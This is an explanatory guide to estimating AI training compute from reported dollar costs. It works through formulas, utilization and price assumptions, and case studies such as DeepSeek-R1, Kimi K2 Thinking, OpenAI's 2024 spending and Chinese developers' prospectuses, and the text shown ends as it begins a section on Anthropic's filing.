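# How to convert a reported AI training cost into an estimate of training compute

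## From dollars to operations: the calculation in outline

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or one multiplication. The totals are very large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose makers published unusually full details, took about 3.8e25 FLOP by the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. (The "e25" is shorthand for "times 10 to the power of 25".)

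Most leading AI companies do not publish their training compute, but information about their spending sometimes becomes public. An executive mentions what a model cost, a company going public has to disclose its computing bills, or a newspaper obtains a budget. You can estimate FLOP from such a figure if you know roughly what an hour on an AI chip costs and how many operations the chip performs in that hour. The calculation takes a minute, but choosing the inputs takes much longer, and a careless choice can change the answer by a factor of ten.

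### Why anyone wants the number

Operations are a more consistent measure of training than dollars or chip-days, because the amount of computation a dollar or a chip-day represents changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that twenty days on one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI training) cover more operations now than they did ten years ago. The price of an hour on the same chip also depends on who is buying and when. A count of operations means the same thing on any hardware in any year, provided everyone counts the same way. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, and some authors count that as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, counts it as two, because chip makers do so when they state a chip's speed. Mixing the conventions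 puts an estimate off by a factor of two, on top of any real uncertainty.

Analysts estimate training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give regulators further reasons to use it. Developers can calculate it before they release a model, or even before they train it, and outsiders can check it. It also rises with cost, so a threshold set in FLOP mostly affects the companies with the most money. They warn, however, that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now get some of their gains from extra computation when a model is used.

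Several laws now set thresholds based on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise (European Commission, *Article 51*), and its developer takes on extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

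Legislators have also set thresholds in dollars. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York originally defined a large developer by its computing costs, which had to exceed $100 million in total and $5 million for at least one frontier model, but the state dropped this test in 2026. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, used both dollars and operations. According to the California State Assembly's summary, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computation cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The bill specified which price to use because a dollar threshold is ambiguous without one.

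Outsiders would rather not estimate compute from cost, but better evidence has become scarce. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and length of training for several of their largest models. The standard methods of estimating compute require these inputs. Without them, a remark about cost may be the only evidence from inside the company.

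### The conversion

The calculation has two steps. The first turns money into time on chips:

> chip-hours = reported dollars × share spent on the final training run ÷ price per chip-hour

The second turns time on chips into operations:

> FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

The final training run is the training that directly produced the released model. It includes the long initial stage on huge amounts of text and the later stages that shape the model's behavior, but not experiments, failed attempts or models that the company never released. The excluded work usually costs more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 10 to 23 percent of what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development. The share in the formula is therefore a small fraction if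 the reported sum covers all of that spending, and 1 if an executive was plainly talking about one run.

A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours. The price per chip-hour may be what a cloud company charges to rent the chip or what an hour costs a developer that owns it, and the two can differ by a factor of about two. Dividing the reported training cost by this price gives the total number of chip-hours. You can't tell from this total whether the developer ran many chips briefly or a few chips for months, but the second step doesn't require that information.

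The 3,600 converts hours to seconds, because chip makers state speed per second. Peak speed is the highest number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s) that the maker gives for the chip in a particular number format, meaning the number of bits that represent each value. Data sheets often list a second, higher speed that assumes "sparsity", which skips some of the calculations. Epoch's guide treats that figure as relevant only to running a finished model, so a training estimate should not use it.

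No training run reaches peak speed. Chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others have ended. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's necessary operations, and Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 percent for language models. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, but those repeat calculations don't count as necessary.

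The second step is standard except for the source of the chip-hours. The European Commission's guidelines for developers (2025) give the formula C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed and U the utilization. A dollar figure gives only the product of N and L. The compute the Commission counts is also close to that of the final training run, though slightly broader. It excludes exploratory research and repeat calculations but includes the compute used to generate training data with another model, if that data is not public. A developer that generates a hundred samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all hundred. An estimate for the final run alone could therefore fall somewhat short of the figure that matters in European law.

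### A worked example

Suppose a company says that a model cost $10 million to train, and suppose (generously) that all of it went on the final run. Suppose also that the company rented H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $2 per chip-hour and ran them at 35 percent utilization. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format.

> $10 million × 1 ÷ $2 = 5 million chip-hours
>
> 5 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 6.2e24 FLOP

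The chip-hours in the middle of the calculation are the only quantity that an outsider can check against other facts. Five million chip-hours is about 2,300 chips running for three months. Erben and colleagues estimate that most leading training runs last two to four months, so the company would have needed a couple of thousand H100s at the time. If it had only 300, either the reported figure or the reading of it is wrong.

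If the price is $1 per chip-hour instead, the same $10 million buys 10 million chip-hours, and the estimate doubles to about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. That moves it from below the EU's threshold of 10^25 to above it, although nothing about the model has changed.

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any term changes the result by the same factor. Doubling the utilization doubles the FLOP, and halving the share halves it. Errors in different terms can cancel or compound. Denain and Wu assume prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main stages of training, on a chip with the same peak speed as the H100. In the example, $10 million buys 1.8e24 FLOP at $3.00 and 15 percent, but 8.3e24 at $1.50 and 35 percent. The estimates differ by nearly five times, even though the example assumes that the chip is known and the accounting question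 is settled. By comparison, the Commission expects a developer's own estimate to be accurate to within 30 percent.

With the same settings, 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a model that just passed SB 1047's compute threshold would also have passed its $100 million cost threshold. At $1.20 per chip-hour, the model would have cost about $96 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

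### Where a cost figure ranks among the methods

If a developer states a model's training compute, Epoch AI records that number. Otherwise, it prefers to count the operations from the model's design, which is easy for most language models. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. Erben and colleagues checked this shortcut for Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8e25 operations, about 6 percent below the 4.06e25 from a more detailed count.

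Epoch ranks the hardware method next. This method is the second step of the conversion, with the chip-time taken from a direct report. For example, OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, an early image model, trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, or 60,000 chip-hours (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Using a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, Epoch estimated 8.1e21 FLOP. It ranks this method lower because the utilization usually has to be guessed, as it was here. The loss of accuracy is modest, since the two methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7 for a handful of models where Epoch could apply both.

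Erben and colleagues would put the hardware method first for regulation because a company may regard its model's design and dataset size as trade secrets, while its chip use is less sensitive and easier for a third party to confirm. That order is sensible for a regulator who can demand records, but it doesn't help an outsider who has neither kind of information.

When neither is available, Epoch estimates compute from performance. It fits curves of test scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses those curves to find the compute that corresponds to a new model's scores. On models held out to test this procedure, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of close to 5 for some models.

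Estimating compute from cost ranks below the hardware method because it is the same method with the chip-hours inferred. The analyst still has to determine the chip and its utilization, and must also find a price for the chip-hours and work out what the money covered. It is less clear whether cost is a better basis than test scores, and this probably depends on how specific the cost remark was. Epoch has used both. Its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, at 1.1e25 FLOP, based on a known training cost and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch estimated a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP from the company's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch labels both estimates "low-precision", as it does most of its estimates from test scores.

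Most published work goes from compute to cost instead. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates chip-hours and multiplies them by a price to measure how fast training costs were rising. Denain and Wu give the full equation, dividing FLOP by peak speed, utilization and 3,600 to get chip-hours, then multiplying by the price per chip-hour. Solving their equation for FLOP gives the conversion above without the share term.

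Turning the equation round can be circular, because many of the dollar figures in circulation come from a calculation like Cottier and colleagues'. They put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million, based on an estimate of its chip-hours. Converting that $40 million back into FLOP with the same assumptions recovers the original estimate, and using different assumptions distorts it, so neither result is new evidence. The conversion is worth doing only on a figure that came from a budget, an invoice or a set of accounts, or from an executive with access to them.

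A figure of that kind leaves four questions to answer. They follow the order of the calculation, which also very roughly ranks them by how much a wrong answer can distort the estimate.

1. What did the money pay for? Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times the part of its value (plus electricity) that the final run used up.
2. At what price per chip-hour did the developer get its computing?
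3. On which chip did the training run, and in which number format?
4. How well did the developer use the chips?

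## Working out what a quoted figure pays for

An estimate of training compute should use only the part of a reported sum that paid for chip time in the final training run. "Training cost" can refer to anything from a few days of extra training to the purchase of thousands of chips, and people often don't say which they mean. The table lists what a figure for one model may cover, some wording that suggests each meaning, and the error in the FLOP estimate from treating the whole sum as the cost of the final run.

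| What the figure covers | Wording that suggests it | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | "pretraining", "the base model" | Too low, by about 5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Post-training only | "built on", "fine-tuned from", or a surprisingly small sum | Too low, by a factor of about 20 for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Final run, experiments and failed runs | "to develop", "R&D", "the project" | Too high, by a factor of about 2.2 (range 1.2 to 4) and probably more for recent models |
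| Staff as well | "total cost", "investment in the model", "the team" | Too high by a further factor of 1.4 to 2 |
| Data as well | "licensing", "labeling", "including data" | Too high, depending on how much went on data |
| Purchase of the cluster | "hardware spend", "built", "capital expenditure" | Too high, often by a factor of ten or more |

These phrases are only hints. "It cost $50 million to train" fits several rows, and when nothing else narrows it down, it is best to calculate the estimate under each plausible reading and report the range.

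### Pretraining and post-training: the DeepSeek-R1 figure

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, produces a base model. Post-training is everything after that, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or to reason step by step. If a cost figure covers only one stage, the compute estimate will be too low, and the error can be small or very large depending on which stage is missing.

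In 2025 CTV News reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, its reasoning model, and contrasted this with much higher figures for American companies. The number comes from a small table in the supplementary material of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which breaks it down as follows:

| | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
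| Creating training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

(The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. R1-Zero is an earlier, more experimental model that DeepSeek trained purely by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers.)

The $294,000 paid only for post-training. DeepSeek started both models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for that base model. The programmer Simon Willison gives the chip time for DeepSeek-V3 as 2,788,000 H800-hours, so the reasoning work added only about 5 percent. Converting $294,000 as if it had paid for all of R1 therefore gives about a twentieth of the right answer. Counting only the base model gives an estimate about 5 percent too low, a trivial error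 beside the uncertainty in the other inputs. The 5 percent figure applies to one model, and other developers may put far more of their compute into post-training.

DeepSeek calculated the table's $294,000 by counting chip-hours and multiplying them by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so the figure is not a record of spending. This makes it unusually easy to convert, because dividing by the same $2 recovers the 147,000 chip-hours exactly. Using a different price, even a more realistic one, would give the wrong number of hours.

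The table also doesn't match the cost of post-training R1. More than two-thirds of the hours went to R1-Zero, a separate model, and the table leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 chips. Neither point matters much once the total includes the base model (R1-Zero is then about 3 percent of it), but both would matter when comparing the cost of reasoning training at two companies.

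### Experiments and failed runs

Before the final training run, developers train small versions of the model, test ideas that mostly don't work, and sometimes abandon a large run partway through. A figure for what a model cost "to develop" normally includes all of this.

To remove this work from a figure, divide by the development multiplier, which is the compute spent developing one model divided by the compute of its final run. Cottier and colleagues put it at 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.2 to 4. They had four pieces of evidence:

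- OpenAI trained several smaller versions of GPT-3, which together took 4.5e22 FLOP, about 14 percent as much as the main run. The multiplier for GPT-3 was therefore at least 1.14, and almost certainly higher, because this leaves out failures and other experiments.
- For BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, smaller models took about 63 percent of the compute, which implies a multiplier of 2.7. Figures for energy agree: the final run used 37 percent of the project's total.
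- The team behind OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, estimated its total cost at "roughly 2x higher" than the largest run. Cottier and colleagues take this to mean about twice as high, although read literally it could mean three times.
- One estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure gave a ratio of 1 to 2 between experimentation and training, or a multiplier of 1.5. The true value is probably higher, because "training" there included some retraining and some searching for good settings.

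The evidence clusters around 2, but the ends of the interval rest more on judgment. The authors set the upper end at 4 because they thought a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run. They then assumed a log-normal distribution, whose median is the geometric midpoint of the interval. The 2.2 is therefore the geometric midpoint of 1.2 and 4, not an average of measured cases.

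Dividing by 2.2 also removes slightly too much, because Cottier and colleagues count fine-tuning, a form of post-training, as work outside the final run, whereas the final run as defined here includes post-training. The difference was negligible for models like GPT-3, but it grows with the compute a developer uses for post-training.

The bigger problem is that this estimate dates from 2024, and its evidence about particular models comes from GPT-3, BLOOM and OPT-175B, all released by 2022. Using later data for whole companies, Denain and Wu estimate that final runs account for only 10 to 23 percent of R&D spending, which would correspond to multipliers of about 4 to 10. These ratios aren't strictly comparable with the earlier one, since a company's R&D budget also pays for research unrelated to the model in question. Still, for a recent model from a large company, 2.2 looks more like a cautious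 minimum than a best guess, and an estimate that uses it should also show the result for a multiplier of 4 or more.

### Staff and data

Staff costs don't pay for computation, so any included in a quoted figure have to be subtracted before converting it to compute. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research and engineering staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. These shares include company stock paid to employees. Without it, the staff share falls to between 19 and 33 percent, so the amount to subtract depends on whether the quoted figure includes stock.

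Cottier and colleagues had no access to payrolls, so they estimated staff costs from the number of contributors each developer listed. They assumed for most models that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of full-time hours on the project, and multiplied by typical pay (a median of $330,000 a year, including stock). Gemini Ultra's staff share of 49 percent is the least typical result. Google listed 941 contributors, compared with OpenAI's 284 for GPT-4, and trained the model on its own TPU chips, which cost it less than buying GPUs would have. Cottier and colleagues advise against applying the staff share to later models.

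Removing both staff and experiments from a figure takes one line:

> cost of the final run = reported cost × (1 − staff share) ÷ development multiplier

For example, say a company states that it spent $50 million developing a model, and that this includes pay and all computing. Using the middle of the staff range, 39 percent, and a multiplier of 2.2:

> $50 million × 0.61 ÷ 2.2 ≈ $14 million

Converting the full $50 million would therefore overstate the FLOP by a factor of about 3.6. The final run's cost could range from $6.4 million, with a staff share of 49 percent and a multiplier of 4, to $30 million, with a staff share of 29 percent and a multiplier of 1.2. Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires both inputs to be at the ends of their ranges.

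The staff share also depends on how you price the computing. Cottier and colleagues used the cost to a developer that owns its chips, and they found that renting costs about twice as much on average. If a developer rents at double the price, the same salaries make up 17 to 32 percent of the total instead of 29 to 49 percent. In the example, the final run would then account for about $17 million of the $50 million.

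Data is harder to remove because there is no comparable estimate of its share. Cottier and colleagues left the cost of acquiring data out of their model and named this as a limitation. If a fifth of a figure went on licenses and labeling, ignoring that would inflate the compute estimate by 25 percent. Some spending on data also pays for compute. OpenAI has had both human experts and AI systems produce new training material, according to an abstract of Seetharaman's 2024 Wall Street Journal article, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. Running the AI systems uses compute, though not as part of the final training run, while the money paid to the experts buys none.

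### The purchase of the cluster

A cluster is the set of connected chips that a training run uses. Its purchase price pays for years of use, and one run accounts for only a small part of that price, so buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost twenty times as much as the final run, according to estimates by Cottier and colleagues.

The ratio of a cluster's purchase price to the value used up by a training run depends heavily on the length of the run. Cottier and colleagues assume depreciation equivalent to about 28 percent a year. At that rate, a new cluster loses around 8 percent of its value during a three-month run, so the purchase price is about 13 times the value used up. For a one-month run, it is nearly 40 times. Across the models they examined, buying the hardware cost 10 to 100 times as much as the run.

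When headlines put the cost of DeepSeek-V3 at "$6 million", the research firm SemiAnalysis objected that this was like quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. It was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Both figures can be right, because the first covers training one model and the second covers all the company's hardware spending. An analyst who took the $500 million as the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 would overstate its compute by a factor of roughly 90.

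### The $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking

DeepSeek published a table that shows what its figure covers. Most press figures come without one, so Kimi K2 Thinking is probably a more typical case. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released this reasoning model in November 2025, and CNBC reported a training cost of $4.6 million. The number spread quickly, usually as evidence that Chinese developers could match American ones for very little money.

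News outlets disagreed about which model the sum paid for. The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025) gives it as the cost of Kimi K2 Thinking, a variant of the earlier model Kimi K2. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* cites an unnamed source "familiar with the matter" for the sum and links it to "the Kimi K2 model". The sum might therefore cover the pretraining of Kimi K2, the extra training that turned it into Kimi K2 Thinking, or both.

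Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered questions about the figure on Reddit a few days later. According to Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, Yang wrote that it was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". This neither confirms nor denies the figure, but it suggests that Yang counts experiments as part of training cost. If so, Moonshot's own total would be higher than the cost of the final run.

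The chip-hours help a little in working out what the $4.6 million covers. Moonshot trains on H800s, as DeepSeek did, and at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the money would buy 2.3 million chip-hours. That is close to the 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3 and about 16 times the 147,000 that DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. So the sum looks more like the cost of a whole pretraining run than of adding reasoning to an existing model. This is weak evidence, because Moonshot may have done much more post-training than DeepSeek, and because the figure comes from one anonymous source whom the company did not back up. An estimate based on it needs a wide range and a note of the figure's source.

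### The half-billion-dollar OpenAI run

In December 2024 Seetharaman reported on OpenAI's effort to build a successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, and put the computing cost of a six-month training run at around half a billion dollars. Of the three figures, this one has the clearest coverage, because it includes only the computing for a single run and so excludes staff and experiments.

At $2 per chip-hour, $500 million buys 250 million chip-hours, or about 57,000 chips running for six months. With H100s at 35 percent utilization, that comes to 3.1e26 FLOP. Recording this as Orion's training compute would be a mistake, for several reasons.

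Seetharaman wrote that such a run "can cost" this much, which describes the general cost of this kind of run, not the bill for one that took place. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, which summarizes the article, adds that the number rests on "public and private estimates" of various aspects of the training. Somebody may well have calculated the cost by multiplying a number of chips by a training time and a price, in which case converting it back to compute would be circular.

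OpenAI had also carried out at least two large runs for Orion by then, each lasting months, and neither had gone as well as its researchers hoped. The project's total cost would have included both runs and smaller tests. Treating that total as the cost of one run would overstate the run's compute by at least a factor of two if the runs were of similar size.

Finally, someone searching for the cost of GPT-5 can easily find the half-billion figure and attach it to the wrong model. The article called the Orion project GPT-5, but OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and used the name GPT-5 for another model that August.

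Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released from spring 2024 to spring 2025, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. If that is right, GPT-4.5's final run cost less than $500 million, which is a reason to treat 3.1e26 FLOP as a high figure for the model. This is only a rough check, because Epoch's number is also an estimate.

### A checklist for cost statements

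Before converting a figure, find the original statement and answer these questions.

1. Who is speaking, and how would they know? A chief executive has seen the bills. An outsider has usually worked from an estimate of the compute, which makes the conversion circular. The often-repeated cost of "over $4.6 million" for GPT-3, for example, came from the cloud company Lambda and not from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024).

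2. When did they say it? The date helps to identify the run, the chip and the price. By coincidence, the press gave almost the same cost for GPT-3 in 2020 and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. GPT-3's main run took about 3e23 FLOP, while $4.6 million spent on H100s at $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilization buys about nine times as much.

3. What were the exact words? Summaries change them. An online abstract of Seetharaman's article describes "multiple training runs, each costing approximately half a billion dollars", which turns a general estimate into a statement about real runs. Yang's reply on Reddit also exists in more than one version. The one in zhangxinyue (2025), an article for the business site TMTPost, mentions "failed experiments", and the one in Lv mentions only experiments.

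4. What was the question? If an interviewer asks whether a model cost $100 million to develop and the executive answers "more than that", the answer covers development, even if the headline says "training". A yes or no means very little without the question.

5. Is the number an estimate or a bound? Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million sets a minimum. Converting it gives a minimum number of FLOP, provided that the reading of what the money covered is right.

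6. Has the run happened yet? In August 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024. Fortune quotes this alongside the costs of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it was a forecast about the industry, and it gives no information about the compute of any existing model.

7. Which currency is it in? The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, prints the Kimi figure as both US$4.6 million and RM19.01 million, and taking the second number for dollars would quadruple the estimate. Even specialists slip: Cottier and colleagues give BLOOM's budget as $3 million in one place and €3 million a few lines later. That error is only about 7 percent, but a mix-up between dollars and yuan would be far larger.

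8. Does the speaker gain from a high number or a low one? A company that wants to look efficient has a reason to quote the post-training alone, and a company facing a legal threshold based on cost has a reason to leave out whatever it can. An executive who is raising money may prefer the total for the whole project, because a large number suggests that few competitors could afford to follow. None of them has to lie. DeepSeek could truthfully have given the cost of R1 as $294,000 or as about $6 million.

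## Getting from a company's accounts to one training run

Some of the best-documented cost figures describe a whole company over a quarter or a year. They come from stock-market filings, from investor documents that leak, and occasionally from testimony. People with access to the books prepared them, so they are usually more reliable than a passing remark about what a model cost. But a company's computing bill also pays for answering customers' requests, for research, and for every other model the company trained in the period. Getting from that bill to one training run takes five steps:

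1. Remove the cost of serving customers, which leaves spending on development compute.
2. Undo any amortization, the accounting practice of spreading one expense over several years.
3. Match the spending to the models that came out of it, which usually reach the public about a quarter later.
4. Estimate how much of the spending went on final training runs, and divide that among the models.
5. Convert the result to FLOP.

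The first four steps give the cost of one final run:

> cost of one final run = development compute spending × share spent on final runs × this model's share of the final runs

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI's 2024 figures are good for practice because Epoch AI has explained how it handled each step. Epoch AI lists three computing expenses for that year, based on reports in The Information and The New York Times. One is inference, which means running finished models, in OpenAI's case mainly for customers.

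| | Reported expense | Estimated spending in 2024 | Development compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $3 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Research | $1 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | No |

Epoch doubled the research figure because OpenAI amortized it over "multiple years", which Epoch assumed meant two. A company that amortizes a $2 billion bill over two years reports $1 billion in each, so the first year's accounts include only half of what it bought. Adding the training figure brings development compute to $5 billion. Epoch combined training and research because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

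Doubling the $1 billion expense assumes that OpenAI amortized research compute over two years and carried nothing over from 2023. If it already amortized research compute in 2023, the $1 billion would include part of that year's bill. On a two-year schedule, a year's actual spending is twice the reported expense, minus the previous year's spending. If OpenAI had spent $800 million on research compute in 2023, the 2024 figure would be $1.2 billion instead of $2 billion. A three-year schedule with nothing carried over would make it $3 billion. Total development compute would then be $4.2 billion or $6 billion, both within 20 percent of Epoch's figure. The later steps can introduce much larger errors.

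The reported figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is only a projection. Epoch checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion. Total computing expenses of about $6 billion fit the company's large losses, and $1.8 billion for inference would leave a plausible margin of about 50 percent. OpenAI owned very little hardware in 2024, so these expenses are bills for rented chips, and a rental price is the right one for the conversion.

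For the third step, Epoch compared the 2024 spending with models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The main ones were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, an early version of the reasoning model o3, and the video generator Sora Turbo. Epoch estimated that the final training runs for all the models cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of the $5 billion.

### GPT-4.5's part of the total

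Epoch knew more about the chips that trained GPT-4.5 than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price:

| | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The chip count is based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another party's estimate. Epoch thinks the run probably lasted from May to September.

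The geometric midpoints of the three ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour. At those values, the run would use 185 million chip-hours and cost $390 million, nearly four-fifths of the $500 million for all the final runs. Using all three low values gives $130 million, and using all three high values gives $1.2 billion, though both extremes are unlikely.

At 35 percent utilization, 185 million chip-hours come to 2.3e26 FLOP. As with DeepSeek's table, starting from the chip-hours is better than starting from the dollar figure calculated from them.

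Now suppose that someone skips the first four steps' worth of care and treats the whole $5 billion as the cost of one run:

> $5 billion ÷ $2 = 2.5 billion chip-hours
>
> 2.5 billion × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 3.1e27 FLOP

This is more than 13 times the estimate for GPT-4.5, which was probably the largest run of the period. For GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, the answer would be 60 to 310 times too high. Even before the conversion to FLOP, the 2.5 billion chip-hours look suspicious, since they would keep 285,000 H100s busy for a full year.

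The result also depends heavily on the choice of release dates. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about five months after the training run probably ended. If Epoch had counted only models released in calendar 2024, it would have missed GPT-4.5 and estimated the cost of final runs at about $110 million, or 2 percent of development compute. A lag of one quarter is a rule of thumb, so it helps to check whether a large model falls just outside the chosen dates.

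GPT-4.5 dominates the total, but some of the smaller items are very uncertain. Epoch's range for Sora Turbo runs from 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilization, a training run at the top of that range would cost $160 million, twice as much as one at the top of the range for GPT-4o. For OpenAI's reasoning models, Epoch assumed that the extra training used between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as training the underlying models.

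### Final-run shares at MiniMax and Z.ai

Final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024, but the share might differ at other companies or in other years. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses, the documents that describe a company to potential investors, disclosed how much each had spent on computing for R&D. Both companies have published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could check the share by estimating the cost of the final runs separately and comparing it with that spending.

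For each company, they took four quarters of spending and the models released in the four quarters that began one quarter later. They took each model's training compute from Epoch's database, or used a range if the developer had published too little. They converted FLOP to dollars. To reflect the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn prices, utilizations and, for models with only a range, FLOP. Each repetition used one price and one utilization for all the models, since market conditions probably affect them all similarly.

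| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Model releases | About April 2024 to March 2025 | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

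MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million, and that it accounted for about 40 percent of the company's training compute for 2025. They consider this reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue that year. Without those models, the company's share falls to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them in the total.

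Z.ai's 12.3 percent is probably a little high, because the company's disclosed spending covers only fees to outside computing providers and omits the equipment it owns or leases. Including that equipment would increase the total and reduce the share. Denain and Wu also give inconsistent ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At the geometric midpoints, the same amount of reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's range, so the choice could matter for reasoning models.

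Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from others which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it. For a fourth company, 10 to 23 percent is a sensible starting range, but the true share could easily lie outside it.

Denain and Wu calculated these shares from estimates of the models' FLOP, so applying the shares to the same companies' models would be circular. The shares are useful for a company whose spending is public but whose models are not.

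You also need to divide the cost of final runs among the models, and there is even less evidence on how to do this. GPT-4.5 accounted for about 8 percent of OpenAI's development compute spending, using the midpoint above, and Hailuo 02 accounted for about 13 percent of MiniMax's. If one of a company's models is clearly larger than the rest, about a tenth of development spending is a reasonable first guess for that model's final run.

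Denain and Wu warn that these percentages are shares of spending, not shares of FLOP. Chips doing research spend more time idle, between experiments or after a failed job, so a dollar of research usually buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. If final runs took 10 percent of the money and ran at 35 percent utilization, while everything else ran at 15 percent, final runs would account for 21 percent of the FLOP. The conversion to FLOP therefore comes last, because once you have isolated the money for a final run, you need only that run's utilization.

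### Anthropic's filing

Denain and Wu hoped that further stock-market listings would provide more data. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, appeared on October 26, 2026. The company revised it several times, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on November 17. It matters which version a news report used, because the first version left out the third quarter, when computing costs jumped.

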